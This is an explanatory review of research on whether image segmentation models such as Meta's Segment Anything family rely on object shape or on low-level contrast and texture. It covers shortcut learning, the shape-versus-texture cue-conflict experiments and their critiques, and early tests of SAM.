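# Do vision segmentation models follow objects or low-level contrast, and how can we test it?

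## What segmentation models do and what counts as a shortcut

Image segmentation is the computer vision task of working out which pixels in an image belong to the same object or the same kind of thing. A segmentation model takes an image and returns a mask, the set of pixels it assigns to an object or class. Medical imaging, self-driving cars and photo editing use these masks.

A segmentation model can find a correct mask in more than one way. In most photographs, a cup differs from the table behind it in brightness, colour and texture along the cup's edge. A model will trace that edge whether it represents the cup as an object or only follows these differences. Researchers disagree about which description fits current models, particularly Meta's Segment Anything models (SAM, SAM 2 and SAM 3), and about whether existing tests can settle the question.

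### Tasks and scores

*Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2024), treats every segmentation model as a function from an image, sometimes with a prompt, to a set of masks, sometimes with class names. Semantic segmentation gives each pixel a class, so two overlapping sheep form a single region labelled "sheep". Instance segmentation separates the first sheep from the second, and panoptic segmentation does both. In promptable segmentation, the user indicates the target with a point, a box or a phrase, and the model usually returns a mask without predicting a class. A semantic model can do well on the sheep by recognising wool, since it doesn't have to separate the animals, but wool gives an instance model little help when two white sheep stand side by side.

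"Label-free" segmentation methods do without the masks drawn or corrected by people that most models learn from. Some train a network on masks that another algorithm computed, and others extract masks from the internal workings of a model built for a different purpose, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, with no further training. *Unsupervised Segmentation in Real-World Images via Spelke Object Inference* (2022) describes a network that learns from moving scenes and then segments still images. Label-free methods are appealing partly because they avoid annotation work. *Segment Anything without Supervision* (2024), which argues for a label-free counterpart to SAM, notes that an annotator needs about 14 seconds per mask even with SAM's help, and that one image can hold more than a hundred masks. Label-free models also bear on the question of shortcuts because they learn without human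 examples of objects, so whatever grouping they learn comes from regularities in the images or in the motion.

The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels that the predicted mask and the true mask share, divided by the number that lie in at least one of them. Suppose an object covers 100 pixels, and a model marks 100 pixels, 80 on the object and 20 on the background. The masks share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so the IoU is 80/120, or about 0.67. A perfect mask scores 1, and a mask that misses the object entirely scores 0. Benchmarks with many classes or objects report the mean, mIoU. The score depends on how many pixels are wrong, not on where they lie. A second model that makes quite different errors, marking 67 of the object's pixels and no background, also scores 0.67.

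### The Segment Anything models

*Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) describes the first SAM, which has three parts. A large image encoder runs once per image and turns the picture into a grid of numerical features. A prompt encoder turns the user's clicks or box into features too. A small mask decoder combines both sets of features and computes, for each location, the probability that it belongs to the target. One click is often ambiguous, since a user who clicks on a shirt may want to select the shirt or the person wearing it. The decoder therefore outputs three masks, roughly for a whole, a part and a subpart, each with the model's estimate of its IoU. Training uses only the error of the best of the three masks.

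SAM's targets were loosely defined from the start. Mintun and colleagues suggested that annotators outline anything they could name or describe, including background material, but did not collect the names. The model itself generated the 1.1 billion masks in the final dataset. The team prompted it with a grid of points on each of 11 million photographs and kept the masks that the model scored highly and that barely changed when the probability threshold was shifted. A region with a crisp border passes this stability test more easily than one with an uncertain border, so the training data may lean towards regions that contrast clearly with their surroundings.

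*SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) extended the design to video. The model has a memory bank of features and masks from recent frames and from frames the user clicked on, and it relates each new frame to that memory before decoding a mask. An additional output predicts whether the target is in view, because an object can pass behind something and come back. On a single image, the memory is empty and SAM 2 behaves like SAM with a newer, faster encoder.

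*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) changed the task. The user types a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus", or draws a box around one example, and the model returns a separate mask for every match in the image or video. Clicks still work as before. A detector finds the matches, and a tracker in the style of SAM 2 follows them from frame to frame. To separate recognising a thing from locating it, a presence token estimates whether the named thing appears anywhere in the picture, and the model multiplies that estimate by each candidate's own score. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) describes the move as one from spatial interaction to semantic inference. This change complicates testing, because when SAM 3 fails on a phrase, it may have failed to recognise something it could have outlined. A result about the first SAM does not carry over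 to SAM 3 without a new experiment. Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026) matters less here, since it mainly speeds up video by tracking up to 16 objects in one pass.

### Cues and objects

A cue is any property of an image that a model can use to locate or identify an object. Contrast is a difference in brightness or colour between neighbouring regions. Texture is the repeated small-scale pattern of a surface, such as fur or brick. Shape is an object's outline and the arrangement of its parts. A model can measure contrast and texture within a small patch, but to measure shape it must relate patches far apart in the image.

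In practice the terms overlap, because an outline is normally visible only where something differs across it. In *Understanding Segment Anything Model*, Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2023) set shape against texture in their tests of SAM and count colour contrast along the object's boundary as the shape cue, although it is contrast by the definitions above. A finding that SAM relies more on texture than on shape could therefore mean, at least in part, that it relies more on one low-level cue than on another.

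Object structure is the set of properties that make a region one object: a closed outline, connected parts, and a unity that survives occlusion, recolouring or motion. The idea comes from psychology. Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021), in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, take physical cohesion as a key criterion and quote a practical test for it: grab some and pull, and "the stuff that comes with your hand is the object." People also perceive more of an object than the image contains. When a ball rolls partly behind a box, they still perceive a whole ball, an effect called amodal completion. The Kanizsa triangle, which *Finding Closure* uses as an example, consists of three black discs with wedges missing. Viewers see a white triangle lying on top of the discs, with sides that continue across blank paper where there is no contrast.

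Babies of three to four months divide a scene almost exclusively by how its surfaces move, according to *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* (Rutar, Markelius and colleagues, 2025), though some experiments suggest that they use static cues too. They see two touching objects as separate once one moves relative to the other. The term "Spelke object", which comes from the work of the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, means physical stuff that moves together when something pushes it. Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025) built a test set called SpelkeBench around this definition in *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, and *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (2026) uses it to test how well a model finds movable objects.

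By that standard, SAM often makes mistakes. Venkatesh and colleagues show that it outlines logos on bottles, shadows and other regions that do not move on their own, which they attribute to a focus on visual distinctiveness over physical structure. But SAM learned to outline parts as well as whole objects, so a logo is a reasonable answer to a click on a logo. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) observe in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* that what counts as an object depends on context and task. Anyone who claims that a model misses the object should therefore specify which object they mean.

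### Shortcuts, and three claims about contrast

The standard account of shortcuts comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images of the same kind, but when the positions changed, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned location rather than shape. The network could have classified the training images in at least three ways: by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on similar images can't show which one it used. Geirhos and colleagues argue that a larger dataset doesn't necessarily help, because the same coincidences persist in very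 large collections. This caution also applies to a model trained on a billion masks.

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the usual data because a cue coincides with the target, and fails when the two no longer coincide. A model can rely on a cue without using a shortcut. Contrast is a legitimate cue, and a segmentation model that ignored it would be of little use. *The development of contour processing*, a review of how human vision matures, describes detecting locally high contrast as an early step that the visual system can build on to assemble contours and infer the edges of objects.

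Saying that a segmentation model relies on contrast can mean three things, and only the third describes a shortcut. The weakest claim is that the model uses contrast, so its masks change when someone lowers the contrast. This is also true of people and is not a fault. A stronger claim is that contrast is enough for the model, so it can produce the right mask even when contrast is the only cue left. This is not a fault either, since a person can trace a shapeless stain on a tablecloth, but it does mean that high scores on ordinary photographs are weak evidence that the model uses anything beyond contrast. The third claim is that the model follows contrast instead of the object when the two suggest different masks.

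The first two claims do not entail the last. A model could lose accuracy in fog and outline stains perfectly, yet still segment the whole object when a shadow falls across it. The claims also need different experiments. Cue suppression, which weakens one cue and measures the drop in performance, tests whether a model uses contrast. Images with only one cue left test whether that cue is enough. Cue-conflict images, in which two cues such as shape and texture suggest different answers, can test what a model does when contrast and object disagree.

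### A disc and three rules

Suppose a dark disc covers a fifth of an image with a light background. Three simple models could segment it. The first marks dark pixels, the second marks the region inside the strongest edge, and the third marks the closed round shape. On every ordinary picture of this kind, all three return exactly the disc and score an IoU of 1, so we can't tell from such pictures which rule a model follows, however many we use.

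If the brightness is reversed, so that the disc is light and the ground is dark, the dark-pixel rule marks the ground and scores 0 because the ground shares no pixels with the disc. The other two rules still score 1, because the outline is as strong and as round as before. A model that passes this test doesn't depend on darkness, but it could still be following the strongest edge rather than the object.

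In the next image, the disc and the ground have the same fine black-and-white checkerboard texture, and only a thin, faint line marks the disc's outline. The dark-pixel rule now marks half the disc and half the ground. If the image has 1,000 pixels and the disc covers 200, the rule marks 100 pixels in the disc and 400 in the ground. The overlap is 100 pixels and the union is 600, so the IoU is 0.17. The strongest edges now surround the individual squares, so the edge rule marks a square and scores close to 0. The rule for closed round things finds the faint circle and scores 1. Even this rule needs some contrast. Without the faint line, a still image contains no trace of the disc, so both the rule and a person would fail. A low score in that case shows missing information, not a shortcut. Low scores on camouflaged test sets, which contain photographs of targets that resemble their surroundings,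 may also reflect missing information.

Last, let a stronger edge cross the disc. On a scale from 0 for black to 100 for white, let the ground be 70, the left half of the disc 50 and the right half 0, and let "dark" mean anything below 60. The step in brightness is 20 along the left side of the outline, 50 down the middle of the disc and 70 along the right side. The strongest closed edge therefore runs around the black half, and the edge rule marks that half alone, for an IoU of 0.5. Both halves are still dark and together still round, so the other rules score 1. (A hard shadow falling across disc and ground alike would have defeated the dark-pixel rule too, so the choice of edge matters.)

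| Image | Mark dark pixels | Mark the region inside the strongest edge | Mark the closed round thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brightness reversed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared texture, faint outline | 0.17 | near 0 | 1 |
| Stronger edge across the disc | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The "closed and round" rule in the last column passes every test but is still a poor way to identify objects. It would mark a circle printed on a wall and miss a square box. If the target is a physical object, this rule is another shortcut, which these tests don't expose.

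Real models are harder to interpret than the three rules because a trained network may combine several cues and weigh them differently from one image to the next. The prompt also matters. If someone clicks on the black half of the disc and SAM returns that half, the mask is a valid part, so an IoU of 0.5 with the whole disc doesn't prove that the model is at fault.

There are three main views of what segmentation models follow. The first, which Zhang and colleagues support for SAM, is that they depend on contrast and texture. The second is that the structure of the whole object guides the mask, even where low-level cues are weak or misleading. The third is that current tests cannot show which of these is true. Rutar and colleagues give this view some support, because they find that benchmarks for object understanding measure isolated abilities and cannot detect when a system fails to combine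 them.

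## Texture and shape in object recognition: the cue-conflict experiment and its critics

The dispute about segmentation models repeats an older one about image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture without marking its pixels. Research on classifiers introduced the idea of setting shape against texture, the images for doing so, and the score that most later work reports. This research can't settle the question for segmentation, because a segmentation model doesn't have to recognise a cat to mask it. But it shows how much such conclusions can depend on how researchers make the test images.

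Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, pass small filters over an image in many layers. On the usual account, early layers detect edges, later layers combine edges into parts such as wheels, and the last layers combine parts into whole objects. This account did not explain why CNNs could still classify images after researchers had scrambled the overall shape, or why they did badly on sketches, which keep the shape but lose the texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) designed an experiment to test whether CNNs rely more on shape or on texture.

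### The cue-conflict experiment

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both indicate a cat. The team first removed one of these cues by using black silhouettes and line drawings. CNNs recognised these far less often than people did. However, a network trained only on photographs may fail on a line drawing just because it looks unlike its training data. The team therefore wanted images that looked fairly natural but had conflicting shape and texture.

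The researchers made the cue-conflict images with style transfer, an algorithm that combines the layout of one picture with the surface statistics of another. For example, a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin produce a cat-shaped figure covered in elephant skin. The sources were 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, spread over 16 categories such as bear, bottle, car and clock. Many manufactured objects have no distinctive surface, so their texture photographs show many of the same object, such as bottles side by side. The researchers made five images for each of the 16 × 16 combinations of shape and texture, or 1,280 in total. They excluded from the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category, because these contain no conflict.

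Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 category icons. Their instructions didn't favour shape or texture. Four CNNs trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, classified the same images. The team grouped ImageNet's categories into the same 16. All four networks classified every source photograph correctly, so a network that ignored the cat's shape in the altered image could still recognise the cat in the original photograph.

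The shape-bias score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

Suppose a network's answer matches the shape on 20 of 100 images, the texture on 60 and neither on 20. Its shape-bias score is 20/80, or 25%, because the score excludes the 20 answers that match neither.

When shape and texture disagreed, people almost always followed shape, while all four networks followed texture more often than shape. Among answers that matched either cue, shape accounted for 95.9% of people's answers, 42.9% of AlexNet's, 31.2% of GoogLeNet's, 22.1% of ResNet-50's and 17.2% of VGG-16's.

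Geirhos and colleagues traced the difference to the training data. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A new ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. The team also tested BagNets, networks that use only small patches of the image and cannot relate distant parts. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right category among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When trained and tested on the repainted ones, it did so for only 10.0%. Local detail is thus enough to do well on much of ImageNet, so training on it does little to make a network learn more. They suggested that texture might be a shortcut in this sense.

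### What later models scored

Architecture alone has brought only modest gains in shape bias, even with vision transformers, which might be expected to use overall shape more because they let each patch of an image exchange information with all the others. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a shape bias of 30% for CMT-B, which combines a transformer with convolution and was trained on ImageNet. The ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions, scores about 60% in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024). CLIP was also trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, so the captions may not explain the whole difference.

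Gavrikov and colleagues then tested vision-language models, which join an image encoder (often CLIP) to a language model and answer questions about pictures. When asked to choose from the 16 categories, these models had shape biases between 52.9% and 73.8%. They therefore followed shape more often than texture, unlike the original CNNs, but remained well below the human figure. When they wrote short captions instead, most scored in a similar range, though one scored 38.2%. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

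The wording of the question also affected the score. Gavrikov and colleagues searched for prompts that favoured one cue or the other, and moved InternVL-Chat 1.1's score from 49% to 72% with little effect on accuracy. The image encoder must therefore pass on information about both cues, and the language model has some influence over which one determines the answer. The few models whose confidence the team could inspect placed nearly all of it on a single option. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most likely answers were the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases. Evidently, a model can hold information about a cue without showing it in its answer.

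### How much texture is in the picture?

Style transfer applies texture to the whole image. In the picture of the cat with elephant skin, the skin fills the background as well as the cat, while the cat's outline takes up only a small part of the frame. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, argue that this imbalance explains much of the result, rather than a bias toward texture.

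Wolff and Wolff began with artificial pictures, each containing two features on a black background. The features were chosen from three shapes, three textures and four coloured discs. They trained a small CNN on some pairings and tested it on others that combined features from different classes. For example, if a plus sign had always meant class 1 and a blue disc class 2, the network's classification of a picture with both showed which feature it favoured. The network favoured features that covered more pixels, and when Wolff and Wolff made the large features small and the small ones large, its preferences reversed. After controlling for size, they found no general preference for shape, texture or colour. The network also favoured a feature less if it varied more, resembled a feature of another class, or was missing from some of the training images.

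They then returned to the original cue-conflict images and painted the background white, but left the textured object unchanged. With no change to the network, the shape bias of a standard ResNet-50 rose from 21.4% to 66.3%. Shrinking the objects to half size raised it to 87.7%. This fits the argument, since halving an object's width and height halves the length of its outline but leaves only a quarter of its textured area. At a quarter of the original size the score reached 89.1%, although the network's answer matched either cue on only 42.7% of the images, compared with 65.8% at the start.

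These figures show that the score depends on both the network and the images. They are weaker evidence that the network represents shape. A white background removes texture, but it also creates a sharp change in brightness and colour around the whole object, and Wolff and Wolff count this extra contrast as part of the shape signal. A simple rule that selects every non-white pixel would also recover the outline.

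Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, reached a similar result with a method from developmental psychology. In the standard experiment, an adult shows a child an unfamiliar object, gives it an invented name such as "dax", and asks which of two other objects is also a dax. One matches the first object's shape and the other matches its texture. From about the age of two, children tend to choose the shape match. The researchers adapted this for a network by giving it images of the three objects, one at a time, and comparing its internal features. A trial counted as a choice of shape if the features of the first image were closer to those of the shape match than to those of the texture match. Every trial therefore produces an answer, and the network doesn't need to name the objects.

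On the original images, this procedure strengthened the texture preference, with ResNet-50 choosing shape in only 2% of trials. When the researchers faded the background to white in steps, all the models chose shape more often. With a fully white background, the vision transformers reached 70–80%, ResNet-50 was slightly above half, and DINO, a ResNet-50 trained without labels, came close to 100%. The supervised models showed much the same pattern under the original classification procedure. The reversal is therefore due to the background rather than the resemblance to child studies.

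Tartaglini and colleagues found that an untrained ResNet-50, with random weights, also strongly preferred shape, so high scores call for caution. In these trials the shape match occupied exactly the same pixels as the first object, so crude overlap could have been enough. When they moved the objects to random positions, the models varied more but still chose shape more often than chance. Their last experiment used 16 unfamiliar shapes filled with 16 textures. Shape preference was lower overall, and some models preferred texture when the shapes were large. With these shapes in random positions, the untrained ResNet-50 performed at chance, while the trained ResNet-50, the vision transformer and CLIP all chose shape more than their untrained counterparts did. This is the study's best evidence that training teaches a network something about shape that it can apply to new objects.

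### Suppressing one cue at a time

When cues conflict, a model can follow one because it is prominent, even if the model could do without that cue on ordinary photographs. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish preference for a cue from reliance on it, and measure reliance by suppressing cues. They also object that the original experiment's transferred "textures" include colour and pieces of outline, that the texture spreads into the background, and that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

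Their test set has 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of the 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid of squares and shuffled the squares. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall arrangement but leaves sizeable parts intact, and a 6 × 6 grid breaks up the parts as well. To disrupt texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail while mostly preserving strong edges. To remove colour, they converted each image to grey. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from a list of words instead of icons, and each person saw only one version of any photograph. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

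| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without fine texture but only 28% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. That drop is hard to explain if the network only recognises textures, because shuffling leaves the texture inside each square intact. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, meaning small-scale contours and parts. Better training with the same architecture removed much of this dependence, and CLIP came closest to the human pattern.

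The comparison between the two cues is less secure, because the alterations removed different amounts of each. On the scales Burgert and colleagues used, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, whereas the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on both cues could therefore lose much more accuracy from the shuffling. People were tested on the same alterations, and ResNet-50 retained 49 percentage points less accuracy than they did after the 6 × 6 shuffle and 18 points less after smoothing. This suggests that it depended more than people on both small-scale structure and fine texture. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods only reduce a cue, and that shuffling adds artificial block edges, which could lower a network's accuracy for reasons unrelated to shape.

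The pattern also changes with the subject matter. The researchers trained the same architecture on medical images and on aerial and satellite photographs. The medical models relied more on colour and the aerial ones more on texture, as one might expect with categories such as farmland and residential areas. A texture preference may just reflect what distinguishes the categories in a given field.

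### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues make the most thorough attempt to replace the cue-conflict experiment. They examine both its images and its score, and offer a new benchmark called REFINED-BIAS.

Kim and colleagues first consider cue leakage, where the texture cue also carries information about shape. If style transfer separated shape from texture cleanly, a network's success with the shapes in the cue-conflict images should correlate with its success on plain silhouettes and on edge drawings, while its success with the textures should be unrelated to both. Comparing results class by class, they found that success with the shapes correlated with success on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, and that success with the textures was correlated with the shape tests too. The "texture" in these images therefore contains some shape. An obvious example is the picture of many bottles used as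 a texture.

The two cues also differ in how easy they are to see. Style transfer has no setting that balances them, so elephant-skin texture may hide the shape of a keyboard in one image, while in another the texture hardly shows. When the researchers asked people to name both cues in the original images, people identified the shape 78% of the time but the texture only 42% of the time, which makes their preference for shape less surprising.

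A third complaint is that the cue-conflict score can ignore the network's actual answer. An ImageNet network ranks 1,000 categories, but the score uses only those that belong to the experiment's 16 categories. Suppose a network sees an image with a cat's shape and ranks rabbit first and cat second. Rabbit is not one of the 16, so the network's answer counts as "cat" and it gets credit for recognising the cat's shape.

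Their objection to the ratio itself needs only a little arithmetic. Let one model name the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2%, and another name the shape on 80% and the texture on 20%:

8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8  and  80 / (80 + 20) = 0.8

Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. Two models can therefore both have a shape bias of 80%, even if one names neither the shape nor the texture on nine images in ten and the other always names one of them. A model can also raise its shape bias without getting better at recognizing shape. If it still names the shape on 20% of images but its texture answers fall from 60% to 20%, its shape bias rises from 25% to 50%.

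This happens with real networks. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input. Kim and colleagues found that the strongest version of one such method raised ResNet-50's shape bias on the cue-conflict images from 22% to 74%. On their own test, which measures the cues separately, the network's score for recognising shape fell from 0.56 to 0.43, and its score for texture from 0.57 to 0.50.

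To build that test, the researchers chose 20 categories that people could recognise easily from one cue, ten from shape, such as the hourglass, and ten from texture, such as the strawberry. They collected 300 photographs for each category. To make a shape image, they isolated the object with a segmentation model, blurred it to suppress surface detail, and turned the remaining contours into white lines on black. To make a texture image, they used software to cut patches from inside the object, away from its boundary, and rearrange them. People then checked the results, though the main analyses led to similar conclusions without this check.

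The score depends on where the correct category ranks among all the network's labels. First place scores 1, second place 1/2, and hundredth place 1/100. The average over all shape images is the network's shape sensitivity, and the average over all texture images is its texture sensitivity. If the correct category ranks 1st, 1st, 2nd and 10th on four shape images, the shape sensitivity is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/4, or 0.65. Plain accuracy would be 0.5 and would not distinguish second place from tenth. The researchers still calculate a preference by dividing shape sensitivity by the sum of the two sensitivities, but they report it alongside the separate values.

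To test whether the new cues are easier to recognize, the researchers had 66 people judge REFINED-BIAS images and 22 judge the original cue-conflict images. They measured agreement within each group using Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce. Kappa was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture on the REFINED-BIAS images, compared with 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture on the original images. The comparison is not quite even, because the smaller group had to name two things from different categories in every image, while the larger group named one. Many participants also came through the researchers' laboratory and acquaintances. Still, 0.29 is low enough to confirm that people often could not agree on the texture in the original images.

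On the new test, the standard ResNet-50 has almost equal sensitivities, 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, so its texture preference disappears. CMT-B, which looked texture-biased on the old images, scores 0.89 for shape and 0.62 for texture. To check the benchmark, the researchers compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained with methods whose effects they could predict. They expected four families of methods to increase shape preference and adversarial training to leave it unchanged. REFINED-BIAS matched all five expectations, but the cue-conflict score showed no significant change for the methods designed specifically to promote shape and a large increase for adversarial training.

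Agreement with expectations is limited evidence, since the expectations could be wrong. The result also depends on the choice of categories. When the researchers repeated the check on categories with less distinctive shapes or textures, the four expected increases were no longer statistically significant, while the effect of adversarial training became significant. They take this as a reason to use distinctive categories, but it could equally mean that the result holds only for objects with a distinctive shape or texture, such as hourglasses and strawberries.

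REFINED-BIAS also measures something different from the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. Each image contains a single cue, so the test shows whether a network can recognize an object from that cue alone, not which cue it would follow if the two conflicted. A network equally sensitive to shape and texture might still classify every cue-conflict image by texture.

### The arrangement of parts

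Recognising an object's outline differs from recognising how its parts fit together. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests the second ability with pairs of pictures made from the same pieces. An image generator produces 16 square tiles that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. At each step, it combines the changes that would improve the wolf with those that would improve the elephant, until the same tiles work for both. Because the tiles are identical, a model that uses only local detail cannot tell the two pictures apart.

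A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. With nine categories, the researchers put chance at 1/81, or about 1.2%. Unlike with the ratio, a model can't improve this score just by becoming worse at texture. Among the 86 models, a ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. Of two vision transformers with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, one trained on labels scored 23.6% and one trained on images with text (SigLIP) scored 77.8%. The best models came close to human performance. BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, which suggests that local clues at the joins between tiles do not reveal the answer.

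The researchers also looked at how the successful models solve the task. In DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, they let each patch exchange information only with its nearest neighbours. The score collapsed when they did this in the middle layers, whereas blocking only the nearest neighbours made little difference. DINOv2 therefore combines information from across the image, as a model that recognises arrangement would have to.

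Shape bias predicts this ability only moderately. The correlation between the two scores was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on repainted images, which had sharply raised ResNet-50's shape bias, and adversarial training both brought little or no improvement on the anagrams. The anagram score also better predicted whether a model classifies a photograph by the object rather than its background, with a correlation of 0.76 against 0.32 for shape bias. Doshi and colleagues used paintings of whole animals and objects from one image generator, so their result may not apply to every kind of arrangement.

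### What is left of the texture bias

The original result does not depend on restricting the labels. When Kim and colleagues let the networks choose from all 1,000 categories, shape bias on the cue-conflict images fell from 22% to 19% for ResNet-50 and from 26% to 20% for AlexNet. Restricting the labels had, if anything, made these networks look less biased towards texture. The ratio does not create the effect either, because the gap is also wide in absolute terms. Wolff and Wolff's figures imply that ResNet-50 named the shape on about 14% of all the original images and the texture on about 52%.

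The human result is also fairly robust. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the experiment with instructions to ignore texture, and people answered almost exactly as before. When told to ignore shape and report the texture, they still favoured shape, with a shape score of roughly 70%. The icons stayed the same, so they may still have influenced the answers, and the textures were hard to read. But participants in Kim and colleagues' study could name the texture in 42% of the images when asked, whereas texture accounted for only about 4% of the scored answers in the original experiment, so difficulty in reading the texture is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

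The claim that CNNs prefer texture does not hold in general. The same ResNet-50 prefers texture when the texture fills the frame and shape when the background is white. Geirhos and colleagues had already tested white backgrounds, using object silhouettes cut out of texture photographs, and also found a weaker texture preference. Their silhouettes lacked the contours inside the object, which may be why the preference only weakened, whereas in Wolff and Wolff's experiment it reversed.

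The word "texture" also doesn't describe very well what the networks followed. The textures contained pieces of shape, and what Burgert and colleagues call "local shape" includes some of the same small-scale structure. The best-supported claim is that older CNNs trained on ImageNet rely heavily on local detail and make poor use of how the parts are arranged overall. The BagNet results and the anagrams both support this claim, and neither depends on the textured backgrounds. The claim applies much less to recent models trained on larger collections or with text.

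People saw the same images, in which elephant skin covered both the cat and the background, and still picked out the cat. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the networks may have failed because they had trouble separating the figure from its background. If so, part of the networks' apparent preference for texture was a failure of segmentation.

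## The case that segmentation models depend on contrast and texture

On this view, a segmentation model places the edge of a mask where the local appearance of the image changes. If so, a change of pattern should be enough to produce a mask, even when the image also shows a different outline, and accuracy should fall as an object looks more like its surroundings. Researchers have tested both predictions on the Segment Anything models. Others have studied whether networks that must also name what they segment learn shape at all.

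### A pattern against an outline

The cue-conflict images from research on classifiers don't create a conflict between masks. In the image of a cat with elephant skin, the skin texture covers the whole frame, so it suggests a label but no region, and the cat is the only thing to mask. Zhang and colleagues therefore made images for the first SAM in which each cue had its own outline.

The texture cue was the silhouette of an animal, such as a bear, filled with one pattern, such as stripes, and surrounded by another, such as a checkerboard. These patterns alternate so finely between colours that the bear's edge has no clear step in colour, only a change of pattern. The shape cue was the outline of a different animal, such as a cat, with the same texture inside and outside. Blending the two cues laid the outline of a cat across a bear made of stripes.

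In most cases SAM's mask followed the pattern. In one image where people easily see a bird, SAM masked an aeroplane defined only by a change in pattern, although the bird's outline still affected the mask where the two regions overlapped. SAM was also tested with each cue alone on a picture of a cat. With only the change in pattern, its mask was close to its mask for the original photograph. The mask was worse with only the boundary, and worst with an edge drawing.

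The evidence is a few pictures without a score, so it can't show how often SAM follows the pattern or by how much. The comparison was also uneven, because the pattern filled a whole region while the competing cue was a thin outline. Wolff and Wolff found that this kind of imbalance changed how much classifiers relied on each cue. A patch of stripes on a checkerboard is also a reasonable thing to select, so the mask of the aeroplane isn't clearly an error.

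Texture also explains the result better than contrast does. A model that followed the strongest steps in brightness would have marked a single stripe or square, like the edge rule in the disc example. SAM instead grouped many stripes into one region and traced its border.

In a follow-up paper, *Robustness of SAM*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a simpler, quantitative test. They applied style transfer to six photographs, making 225 versions of each in five artistic styles, and compared SAM's mask on each version with its mask on the original. The average IoU ranged from 0.61 for the naturalist style to 0.75 for the suprematist style. For individual objects, it ranged from 0.42 (an aeroplane in the naturalist style) to 0.89 (a bear in the cartoon style). Changing the texture of the whole image therefore changes SAM's masks, often considerably, even where people can still see the object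 clearly. But these images contain no competing outline, and style transfer can damage the object's outline as well as its texture.

### Textural separability

A group at Duke University has made a more detailed case. Zhang, Konz and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Limits of Segmentation Foundation Models*, tested two sizes each of SAM, SAM 2 and HQ-SAM, an adaptation of SAM for thin and intricate objects. They wanted to predict where these models fail from a measurable property of the object. One such property is textural separability, which is how accurately a simple classifier can tell the object's low-level features from those just outside its boundary. They calculate it as follows:

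1. Pass the image through the first layer of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. At each position on a grid, this layer outputs a set of numbers that describe the edges and fine pattern in a window of 7 × 7 pixels.
2. Shrink the object's true mask to the size of the grid.
3. Expand the mask by five grid positions and subtract the original mask, which leaves a ring just outside the object.
4. Train a logistic regression, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers, to tell positions in the object from positions in the ring.
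5. Measure its accuracy on test positions. This accuracy is the object's textural separability.

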